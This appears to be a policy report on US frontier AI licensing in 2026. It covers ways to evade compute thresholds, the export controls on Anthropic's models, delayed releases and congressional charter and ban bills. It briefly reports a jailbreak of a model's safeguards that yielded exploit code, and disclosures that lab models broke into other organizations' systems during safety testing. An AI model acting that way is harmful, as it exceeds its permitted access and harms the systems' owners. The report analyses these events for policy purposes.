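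Using false accounts breaks the provider's terms of service and may be fraud. It would not necessarily violate a licensing requirement for training, because the copying developer's own training run could stay below the threshold. Model providers could check their customers more carefully, and the three agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspicious accounts. A government program could do more by keeping its best models to itself, which would stop outsiders from copying them but would also deny the public access.

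### Splitting the training

Dividing a run among several data centers does not reduce its total compute, so a license triggered at 10^26 operations would still apply. Dividing the run mainly makes it harder to detect. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own sites from volunteers who pool computers over the internet. The companies' sites would still be conspicuous. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites, each drawing about as much power as a large city.

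Training over the internet is much harder. The computers in a run normally share their updates after every batch of data. With a typical home connection, training a model of 671 billion weights this way would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A method called DiLoCo lets each computer or site work alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges, and developers also compress what they send. These savings have made several public projects possible:

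| Model | Organization | Weights | What the network did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol Model | Pluralis Research | 8 billion | Pretraining |
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | Pretraining on 1 trillion tokens |
| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning on an existing model |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | Pretraining |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | Pretraining, completed by March 2026 |

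These models are further from the frontier in training compute than in number of weights. INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10^22 operations, and the largest pretraining runs of this kind Epoch AI had counted by December 2025 used about 6 × 10^23, or 0.6 percent of a 10^26 threshold. Covenant AI's network, the largest then active, could perform about 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second. It would need three and a half years to reach 10^26, while a leading data center would need less than four days.

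Splitting a training run across eight sites instead of one is also like losing a third of the compute, and a simple extrapolation suggests that a developer using 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute. Training over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year, much faster than frontier training, but Epoch AI still considers it unlikely to catch up this decade. A rule holding the coordinator responsible for the whole run would work against a company, but perhaps not against an anonymous network with members in many countries.

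Dividing a run among companies is cheaper and could be more effective. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sells the weights to a sister company, which trains it with another 6 × 10^25. Each company has stayed below the threshold, but the model has used 1.2 × 10^26. The only extra cost is legal fees, and with enough companies the model could be trained with any amount of compute. This would be lawful only if the statute counted each company's training separately. The statute could prevent it by counting all the compute used to train a model, whoever owned the model at the time. It would be harder to decide whether several smaller models that work together in one product should count as one.

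### Training abroad

If the license covered only training in the United States, an American company could lawfully train in a rented data center abroad. It would have to persuade its staff to move or work remotely, and it would depend on a foreign government for power and permits. It would also need chips, and Belfield proposes an agreement barring countries without certified AI regulation from importing the most advanced ones.

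Such an agreement would matter less to a country that makes its own chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Huawei's data center in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. That is still equivalent to about 105,000 H100s. If Huawei's chips ran as efficiently as Nvidia's usually do, an assumption that favors Huawei, the data center could complete 10^26 operations in four weeks and 10^27 in about nine months. China's shortage of chips is a serious handicap at the frontier but would not keep a developer below the usual American threshold.

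Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, led analysts to predict that China could narrow its gap with the United States within "weeks", Shen (2026) reported in July in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. It is much less certain that an American team could do as well by moving abroad. The team would lack Moonshot's local connections, and the Chinese government would probably make demands if it used a data center in China.

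Congress could extend the license to American citizens and companies wherever they train. The export rules of 2022 set a precedent by restricting Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China. An American who trained a model abroad without permission would then break the law, but a foreign founder with no American ties would not. The government could also require a license to sell any large model in the United States, wherever the developer had trained it. This could strain diplomatic relations. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has already threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models.

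### Hiding or misreporting a run

A developer could also train above the threshold and lie about it, which would be a violation however Congress wrote the law. The compute used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a company that secretly exceeded the threshold by 10 percent would gain only about three weeks of that growth. Using ten times the threshold would gain about 17 months, but the company would have to explain its extra chips and electricity use.

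Buyers can hide chips, but a working data center would be much harder to hide. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes trade data suggesting that smugglers sent $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that is 75,000 chips. A developer who had them all could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 39 days.

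Regulators could not rely on a model's performance to expose a false report. Efficiency is improving so quickly that a company with a surprisingly good model could plausibly claim to have found a better training method. Regulators would need a witness or records from the data center.

### Whether an evader could become a serious rival

A company that has to hide its existence cannot advertise for staff, raise money publicly or sell its best model under its own name, which severely limits its size. If a few discreet investors gave it $500 million and it spent everything on a single run, it could afford about 4 × 10^26 operations at the B200 prices used earlier, nearly as many as xAI used for Grok 3. But Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing bill for July through September 2026 at almost $10 billion, or more than $500 million every five days. Anthropic spent only $433 million in all of 2023.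 It can sustain the higher spending because it has openly raised money and sells to millions of people. A secret developer could perhaps train one dangerous model, which is a good reason to look for it, but it could not afford to compete for long.

The argument is weaker against a company that operates in public and lies only about its compute. Such a company could still recruit, raise money and sell its model while a few insiders kept the secret. Its investors could lose the whole company if the lie were discovered, but they might not know about this risk.

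The need for secrecy limits only the entrants that the license makes illegal. Companies that avoid the license lawfully can do business openly and grow, including Moonshot and American start-ups that train below the threshold or adapt Moonshot's Kimi. If the license stopped new American developers from training large models while Moonshot continued to publish its weights, the government program might end up with fewer rivals at home and a stronger one in Beijing. To keep Moonshot's models out of the American market, the government would have to restrict what Americans could download and run, a much broader power than licensing a few training runs.

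Foreign developers are still behind. If the government program stopped improving its models and Moonshot continued at its recent pace, Moonshot would close a 93-day lag in about three months. Moonshot might also slow down if it relies heavily on learning from American models, because it would have less to copy once the program stopped releasing better ones.

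## June–September 2026: Release approval without a licensing law

Congress had passed no licensing law by the summer of 2026, when the Trump administration forced Anthropic's two newest models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold back its own. Neither action stopped anyone from training a model, but together they are the best evidence so far of how the US government behaves when it controls who may release a frontier model. The White House denies that it has this control.

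### The June 2 order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a model called Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. By early May, the government had agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had updated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and cyber defense, would decide which models did well enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received the model, and could help the government select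 those partners. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) reported that a May draft had allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

The 30 days run only until the trusted partners get the model. The order sets no limit on how long they can have it before the public does, and it gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

The order's statement that it does not authorize licensing applies only to the section that sets up the voluntary review. Another section preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

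### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for cyber defense.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a license and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real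 time.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

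The controls ended in two steps. A June 26 letter let Anthropic provide Mythos without a license to organizations listed in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Mythos and Fable, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Fable returned to the public on July 1.

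Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that materially advance national security capabilities, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. Commerce never published its conditions for lifting the controls, so it is unclear how much these promises mattered to that decision. But the June 26 letter mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. After the license requirement ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on which other organizations could have Mythos.

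### The law behind the letter

Export rules normally list controlled goods and destinations publicly, but Commerce can also use an "is-informed" letter to privately tell a single company that it needs a license for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific parties in China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

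The letter relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets Commerce require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

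Mayer Brown finds several weaknesses in this use of the law. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving the code, is not an export. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter applied it to every foreigner. A pending bill would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

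An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days, so a court might never decide whether it did. An order like this can keep a model off the market for weeks before a judge considers whether it is lawful.

### GPT-5.6 waits two weeks

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

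OpenAI complied on June 26. The newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported about 20 approved organizations. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the government had to clear customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

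Commerce's testing center, CAISI, then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model, and OpenAI released it to the public on July 9.

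The White House rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that release decisions rested entirely with the companies. The official cited the June 2 order as barring mandatory licensing, but the order says only that its section on frontier models does not authorize such licensing.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. The June order classifies the threshold for covered models but not the framework itself. The official said the government does not have to broadcast everything that is unclassified.

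Most public information about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. They told Axios (*Scoop*, August 4, 2026) that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It excludes models with openly published weights. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review.

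The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices on September 1 to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026).

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump signed a separate voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary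 "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that he planned to name about ten people to oversee it and told reporters that the companies would be policing each other.

None of the accord's reported terms requires a company to wait for approval. The accord also says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. If Congress did so, a new developer would have to meet standards that the established companies had agreed to first. The known terms would be a minor obstacle for a start-up with billions of dollars, which could afford an audit and a board committee.

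### Whether this was licensing

Critics call the result de facto licensing, government control over releases that works like a license although no statute requires one. Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together created such a system, though he concedes that no single step did. In his view, the President now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He thinks the Anthropic order was an implicit threat to every other developer, which made later cooperation voluntary in name only.

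Some critics on the right agree. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, apparently not even the administration, knew the requirements for approval.

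The government's measures differed a great deal in legal force:

| Measure | Legally binding? | Known effect on releases |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Anthropic, June 12–30 | Yes, with civil and criminal penalties | Took both models off the market |
| Request to OpenAI, June | No | Limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 organizations for 13 days |
| Framework, August | No, according to the White House | Up to 30 days of government review before trusted partners get the model |
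| Accord, September | No | None |

For 18 days Anthropic was under a real licensing requirement, because it had to wait even if the government did nothing. The requirement covered only foreign nationals, so a company that could verify its customers' citizenship might have continued to sell to Americans.

OpenAI could legally have launched GPT-5.6 without waiting, but it called holding back "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests it expected a worse result if it refused the request. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the request as evidence that Anthropic had not simply been singled out.

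De facto licensing is therefore a fair description of June and early July. It is a less certain description of the framework, because the public does not know what happens to a developer that declines the review or does badly in it.

### The case for the government's action

The administration said it was concerned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, which cites a letter obtained by Reuters. The concern was plausible. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Fable's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. If officials believed the safeguards had failed, waiting for Congress or a formal rule could have given attackers months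 to use the model. Mayer Brown, despite its doubts about the law, accepts that the risk had a factual basis in the public record. Conner also concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The controls were also brief, and the government lifted them after Anthropic improved the filter. Later events strengthened the general case for testing models before release. By early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that a model had broken into another organization's systems during safety testing.

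The case for this particular order is weaker. If Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration, removing Fable did little to keep that ability from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, however. The bypass might also have exposed something worse than the one demonstration, but the government has not published evidence that it did.

Anthropic had also worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this cooperation did not prevent the order. The company was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, which had designated it a supply chain risk in February. Just Security notes that this led some people to suspect the government of targeting Anthropic. The later request to OpenAI makes that explanation less likely, though Anthropic received an order rather than a request. That difference could also reflect timing, since Fable was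 already public when officials learned of the bypass.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process, set by statute, that applies equally to all frontier developers. Commerce could have moved closer to this without a new law by publishing a control with technical criteria, as Mayer Brown suggests. Every developer would then at least have known which models concerned the government.

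### What a new developer can still do

Nothing in the order, the reported framework or the accord requires approval before a training run, so they would not stop a newcomer from training a frontier model and catching up technically with a government program. The newcomer could also use its model in-house, at least until the government intervened.

An export order could also affect in-house work. The June 12 letter covered foreign employees, so a similar letter to a start-up would bar its foreign employees from accessing its own model. A start-up with 20 foreign nationals among its 50 employees would lose 40 percent of its staff for any work that required that access. Commerce has not issued such an order for a model still in training, and it is uncertain whether a court would allow one.

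An 18-day ban would also hurt a start-up with only one product more than it hurt Anthropic, which could keep selling its older models. The 30-day review is a smaller burden, because frontier training compute grows about 14 percent in 30 days at its recent pace, and established developers under review would have to wait too. The limits on staff access could still slow a small company that relies on its newest model for research.

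The threshold score is classified, which makes it hard for a start-up to plan. It cannot deliberately build a model that stays below the threshold, or tell investors with confidence whether the government will want to review the model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the process to operate like a classified intelligence function. Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since a public test of hacking ability could help developers game the results and might reveal which attacks worry the NSA most.

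Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, which should help a start-up that knows which officials to contact. Companies with less advanced models appear likely to be left out, according to Axios, so the uncertainty would mainly affect an entrant as it approached the frontier. In a June 18 letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick how other developers could judge whether they might face restrictions like Anthropic's.

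The framework reportedly excludes open models, so entrants can avoid it by publishing their weights. This could help companies that do so, such as Thinking Machines. But Nolan reports fears that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Both effects are plausible, and there is no data yet to show which is larger. A start-up that planned to sell access to a closed model would have to change its business to use this route.

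Established companies have had far more opportunity to shape the system. Three of them commented on the draft framework, Altman spoke with two Cabinet secretaries, and Anthropic could offer the government staff and computing power. Companies not invited to the August briefing did not know what the framework contained. A start-up with 50 employees could hardly send a team to Washington for two weeks, although one led by a famous researcher might still reach officials.

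The idea that this access will lead officials to favor incumbents is conjecture. Officials are not publicly known to have refused or delayed any new developer's model under the framework, and the company that suffered most in June was one of the three leaders. Good relations with the administration may matter more than a company's size or age.

The choice of trusted partners could also affect competition. A partner gets to use a better model before its competitors do, which could be valuable to a bank, a security company or another AI developer. The public does not know who the framework's partners are or how the government chooses them. Any established AI companies among them could study a newcomer's model before it went on sale and report its weaknesses to officials. There is no evidence that anyone has done this to harm a competitor, though a report by researchers at Amazon, which develops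 its own models, led to the order against Anthropic.

If the government owned a frontier program, officials could use the same tools to protect it, by calling a rival's model a security risk and holding up its release. An export order would be legally vulnerable, especially if it lasted long enough for a court to rule. A quiet request might be more effective, because a company that agrees to wait has no order to challenge.

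## September–December 2026: Charter and permit bills in Congress

The summer's release approvals did not cover training. In the autumn, progressives in Congress published two proposals that would require AI companies to have permission to operate. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538, comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. The National AI Charter Act, from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, is a framework and not yet a bill. The sponsors want to restrain AI companies, not protect a government program, but either proposal would give the government most of the legal power it would need to keep out such a program's rivals.

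### The ban and the pause

The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines it as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before the bill, set a lower threshold, covering any system that could match people across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The change matters because a model can match people at many kinds of work well before it beats them at most. Even under the later definition, the company Safe Superintelligence would need a different goal.

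The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in most earlier American proposals, and a run of that size costs about $14 million at this report's assumed prices. Stan reports that the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

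Nobody can say how long that would take. Mark and Scher estimate that the procedural steps alone can take a year for a major rule. The department would first have to hire people to write the rule, so two years seems plausible. "Fully staffed" is an odd condition, since government agencies often have vacancies. Read strictly, it would let a President prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. A President who wanted to protect a government program could use this to keep out every newcomer without rejecting any applications.

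A pause would at least treat private developers more equally than a slow license review does, because the leaders would have to stop too, and the newcomer would not fall further behind them in training compute. But the leaders would already have frontier models, and if they could keep selling them, they would have income throughout the pause while the newcomer had none.

The newcomer could also keep training below the threshold. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, after two years a run just under 10^25 operations would match the capability of a run of about 9 × 10^25 today. At 13-fold a year, it would match a run of 1.7 × 10^27, more than any of the new developers is known to have used. Progress during a pause would probably be slower than either rate, since small developers learn a lot from frontier models and the people who build them. Still,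 a fixed threshold might not limit capabilities for the whole of a long pause, so the sponsors would let the department change it.

### Permission to develop or to deploy

Press accounts of the bill seem to disagree about what a company would need permission for. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote for the Associated Press that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Wilkins, citing the bill's language, described credentials that would allow companies to work on advanced AI at all.

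Both are right, because the bill combines several kinds of control. In Stan's account of the summary, the department would have to charter every company that "builds or sells" advanced AI. The department's rules would then require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A company therefore could not legally train a covered model without a charter, even for its own use, or release one without further approval.

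It is less clear whether the department can reject a company's development plan. If it can, every large run needs its own license. If the company only has to submit the plan, the plan works like the notification in the Romney framework of 2024, and a chartered company could begin training without waiting. In either case, the charter is the bigger obstacle for an entrant because it comes first.

The word "sells" widens the bill's reach. A small company that offers customers an adapted version of a large open model might need a charter even if it did almost no training itself. That would close one of the easiest ways around a training license, but it would also cover many companies that are not trying to build frontier models.

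### The secretary's powers

Wilkins reports that companies would have to give the secretary of the new department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers. Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938, by contrast, relies on companies to hand over material. Complete access would make unlicensed runs much harder to hide, at least for companies the department already knows about. It would also let officials see a start-up's methods before the start-up had sold anything.

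The Sanders–Casar bill would also give the secretary full authority to define "advanced" AI and to change the threshold as the technology changes. S. 2938 would require Congress to approve any change, and the FRONTIER Act would allow officials only to raise the thresholds. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a start-up could raise money for a run of 9 × 10^24 operations and learn before the run began that it needed a charter. The power to change the threshold is reasonable for safety, since efficient models can be as dangerous as expensive ones, but an official could also use it to exclude a particular company.

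The grounds for refusal look broad too. Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign to watch for. Almost any capable language model can deceive someone if a user asks it to play a part. The department would have to decide how much deception to allow, and that standard would largely determine who gets to build frontier AI. A strict reading would disqualify nearly every applicant.

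The penalties are the heaviest in any of these proposals. Sanders and Casar would punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison, which they compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face "the corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to the business. Unlike a daily fine, dissolution would take away everything the company hoped to gain from the model. Wilkins adds ten-year bans on individual employees working in the industry.

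The department would be part of the Cabinet, and its secretary would answer directly to the President, whereas the Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023 proposed an "independent oversight body". A President who also controlled a government AI program would appoint the official who chartered its rivals.

It is also unclear whether such a program would need a charter. The sponsors' summary forbids any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence. Courts usually presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government, though "entity" might. If "entity" covered federal agencies, the ban would stop a government program from building superintelligence too, and there would be less of a lead to protect. Otherwise, only outsiders would be banned. Congress could resolve this by stating in the bill whether the ban applies to federal agencies.

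### Jayapal's charter for every AI company

Jayapal's framework, released on October 1, has no compute threshold. It would require every AI company to hold a federal charter to do business in the United States, according to her office's announcement, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Swenson, 2026). The charter would combine the constant oversight and structural limits of national banking with federal testing before release. The announcement cites nuclear materials and dangerous weapons as models for the testing. Companies that refused the terms, broke them or endangered the public would be shut down.

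The charter requirement is broad because of the harms Jayapal has in mind. Her article, The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), opens with a 19-year-old who died after turning to ChatGPT for advice about drugs. A small company's chatbot could give equally bad advice, so a charter meant to prevent such deaths can't be limited to frontier developers. But unless Congress defined "AI company" narrowly, a company that makes scheduling software for dentists would join the same application queue as one planning a training run of 10^26 operations. The regulator could face thousands of applications and, with no deadline, would delay a serious entrant without meaning to.

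The terms go well beyond safety to cover surveillance, the treatment of workers and market power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that unions and public-interest representatives would get seats on company boards. Swenson says the framework would leave federal, state and local laws in force and make breaking them a charter violation. A dispute over wages or privacy that would normally end in a fine could then put a company's right to exist at risk. Google could fight such a case for years, but investors might stop talking to a start-up as soon as the dispute began.

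The effect of a bank-style charter on new AI developers would depend on which banking requirements Congress copied. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, considers whether a proposed bank has competent founders, enough capital, and a reasonable expectation of becoming profitable. A frontier start-up with $2 billion and well-known founders would do well on the first two but badly on the third, since even the leading AI companies have spent years losing money. A profitability test makes sense for a bank, which holds people's savings, but unprofitability would be a strange reason to refuse a charter to an AI lab whose investors know the risk.

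Bank regulators have also refused charters because they thought there were enough banks. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Comptroller had turned down a proposed bank in Hartsville, South Carolina, after finding no need for another there. The Supreme Court held that judges should review such a decision on the agency's own record and not hold a new trial on the facts. If a charter law for AI included a similar test of need, a government with its own program could easily say that the country had enough frontier developers.

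### Whether separation would help new developers

Jayapal argues in her announcement that the charter would break Big Tech's grip on AI by admitting only companies that accept its terms. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) compares her plan to the 1933 banking law, which kept ordinary banks out of most of the securities business until Congress repealed that part in 1999. The same separation in AI would bar companies that own data centers from owning companies that build models.

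There is a good case that this would help independent start-ups, because a cloud provider with no model of its own has no reason to keep its best chips for itself or to use what it learns from customers to compete with them. The framework would also ban training on data that companies gather by tracking people online. Newcomers have little of that data, so they would lose less than Google or Meta.

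The separation could also cut off money and chips for new developers, which depend heavily on the companies that Jayapal wants to keep out of AI. Nvidia, for example, has invested in Safe Superintelligence, Reflection and Thinking Machines. If the rule banned shareholdings as well as outright ownership, and treated chipmakers as infrastructure, these three developers would have to find other investors. They might manage it, but they could lose the chips that came with Nvidia's investment.

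Large companies new to the field would lose the most. Microsoft and Amazon both own huge data centers and have begun building their own models, so they would have to choose between the two businesses. SpaceX would have to separate its data centers from xAI, the only American newcomer since 2023 to reach the frontier. Separation would therefore change which companies can enter, but it is hard to tell whether it would increase their number.

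A law barring companies that own data centers from building models might be convenient for a government program. The program's only possible rivals would be start-ups that rent their chips, and the government could then put pressure on the few companies that rent them out.

### Proposals that stop short of a license

Other members of Congress have proposed rules that would let developers train without seeking permission. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft in June that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion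 Draft)* describes a system built on company safety frameworks, incident reports and "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that check a developer's work. The FRONTIER Act also relies on outside assessors.

Stan reported in September that the Senate draft, which pairs a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, would also override state AI laws. That would help a new developer with few lawyers, because it could deal with one government instead of dozens. Jayapal's framework would instead add a federal charter to whatever the states require.

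The table shows how the main proposals would apply to one company, the "big spender" from the earlier comparison of triggers. The company has $2 billion and no revenue, and it plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for about $280 million.

| Proposal | Trigger | Stage | Who decides | Ground for refusal | Appeal | Penalty | Effect on the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10^25 operations, which the secretary can change | Development, sale and release | Secretary of AI | Failing the department's rules, or dangerous abilities | Courts, unless Congress limits review | Dissolution, prison, industry bans | Cannot train during the pause, then needs a charter |
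| Jayapal framework | Being an AI company | Doing business, with tests before release | Federal charter authority | Failing any charter term | Courts, unless Congress limits review | Shutdown | Needs a charter first, and may lose some investors |
| FRONTIER Act | Compute, with revenue and spending for a stricter tier | No approval needed | Outside assessors, for the largest developers | None | No refusal to appeal | No license to lose | Can train at once |
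| Senate talks | Under negotiation | Release | Federal officials | An unsafe model | Under negotiation | Under negotiation | Can train, but might not be able to sell |

The Sanders–Casar bill would hurt this company mainly by delaying it. Suppose the pause lasted two years and the charter took another four months. Training on 20,000 H100 chips would take about nine and a half months, and approval to release the model might take three more. The company would reach the market almost three and a half years after the bill became law. With 50 employees at $1 million each a year, it would spend about $170 million on staff in that time. Staff and the training run together would cost $450 million, less than a quarter of the company's money.

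A company willing to wait could therefore survive, as Safe Superintelligence has survived more than two years without a product. Keeping its researchers would be harder. They could work on small models during the pause, but people who join a frontier start-up usually want to build larger ones, and foreign companies outside the ban could offer them that work. A company that had already signed an expensive lease for chips would have to get out of it quickly.

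The FRONTIER Act would barely affect the same company at first, because with no revenue it would stay out of the stricter tier however much it spent. Under the Senate approach, it could also train immediately and use the model in-house, but its investors would be paying $280 million for a model that officials might not let it sell. The outlook would depend on details the negotiators have not yet published, especially whether "unsafe" means that a model failed a test or that an official judged it unsafe.

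Two more plans, the outline of a SAFE AI Act and a bill to create an AI Safety Board, would not require a license either. The board would get 45 days of access to models. If a developer had to hold back its model for all 45 days, frontier training compute would grow about 22 percent during the delay at its recent pace. That would inconvenience a start-up with $2 billion but would not keep it from entering the market.

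### Supporters, opponents and the companies

Supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause the AI industry, include several employees of leading AI companies, Cappelletti reports. Among them are Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". A few endorsements are weak evidence of what most employees think, but they suggest that a company would have trouble keeping an illegal training run secret.

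Even some groups that worry about superintelligence had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Casar acknowledged another objection, which he said some people in the tech industry had raised, that the United States should not pause without an international agreement. The bill would instruct the new department to work with the State Department to seek one, but the American pause would start first. The objection is serious because Chinese open models are already close to American models in capability.

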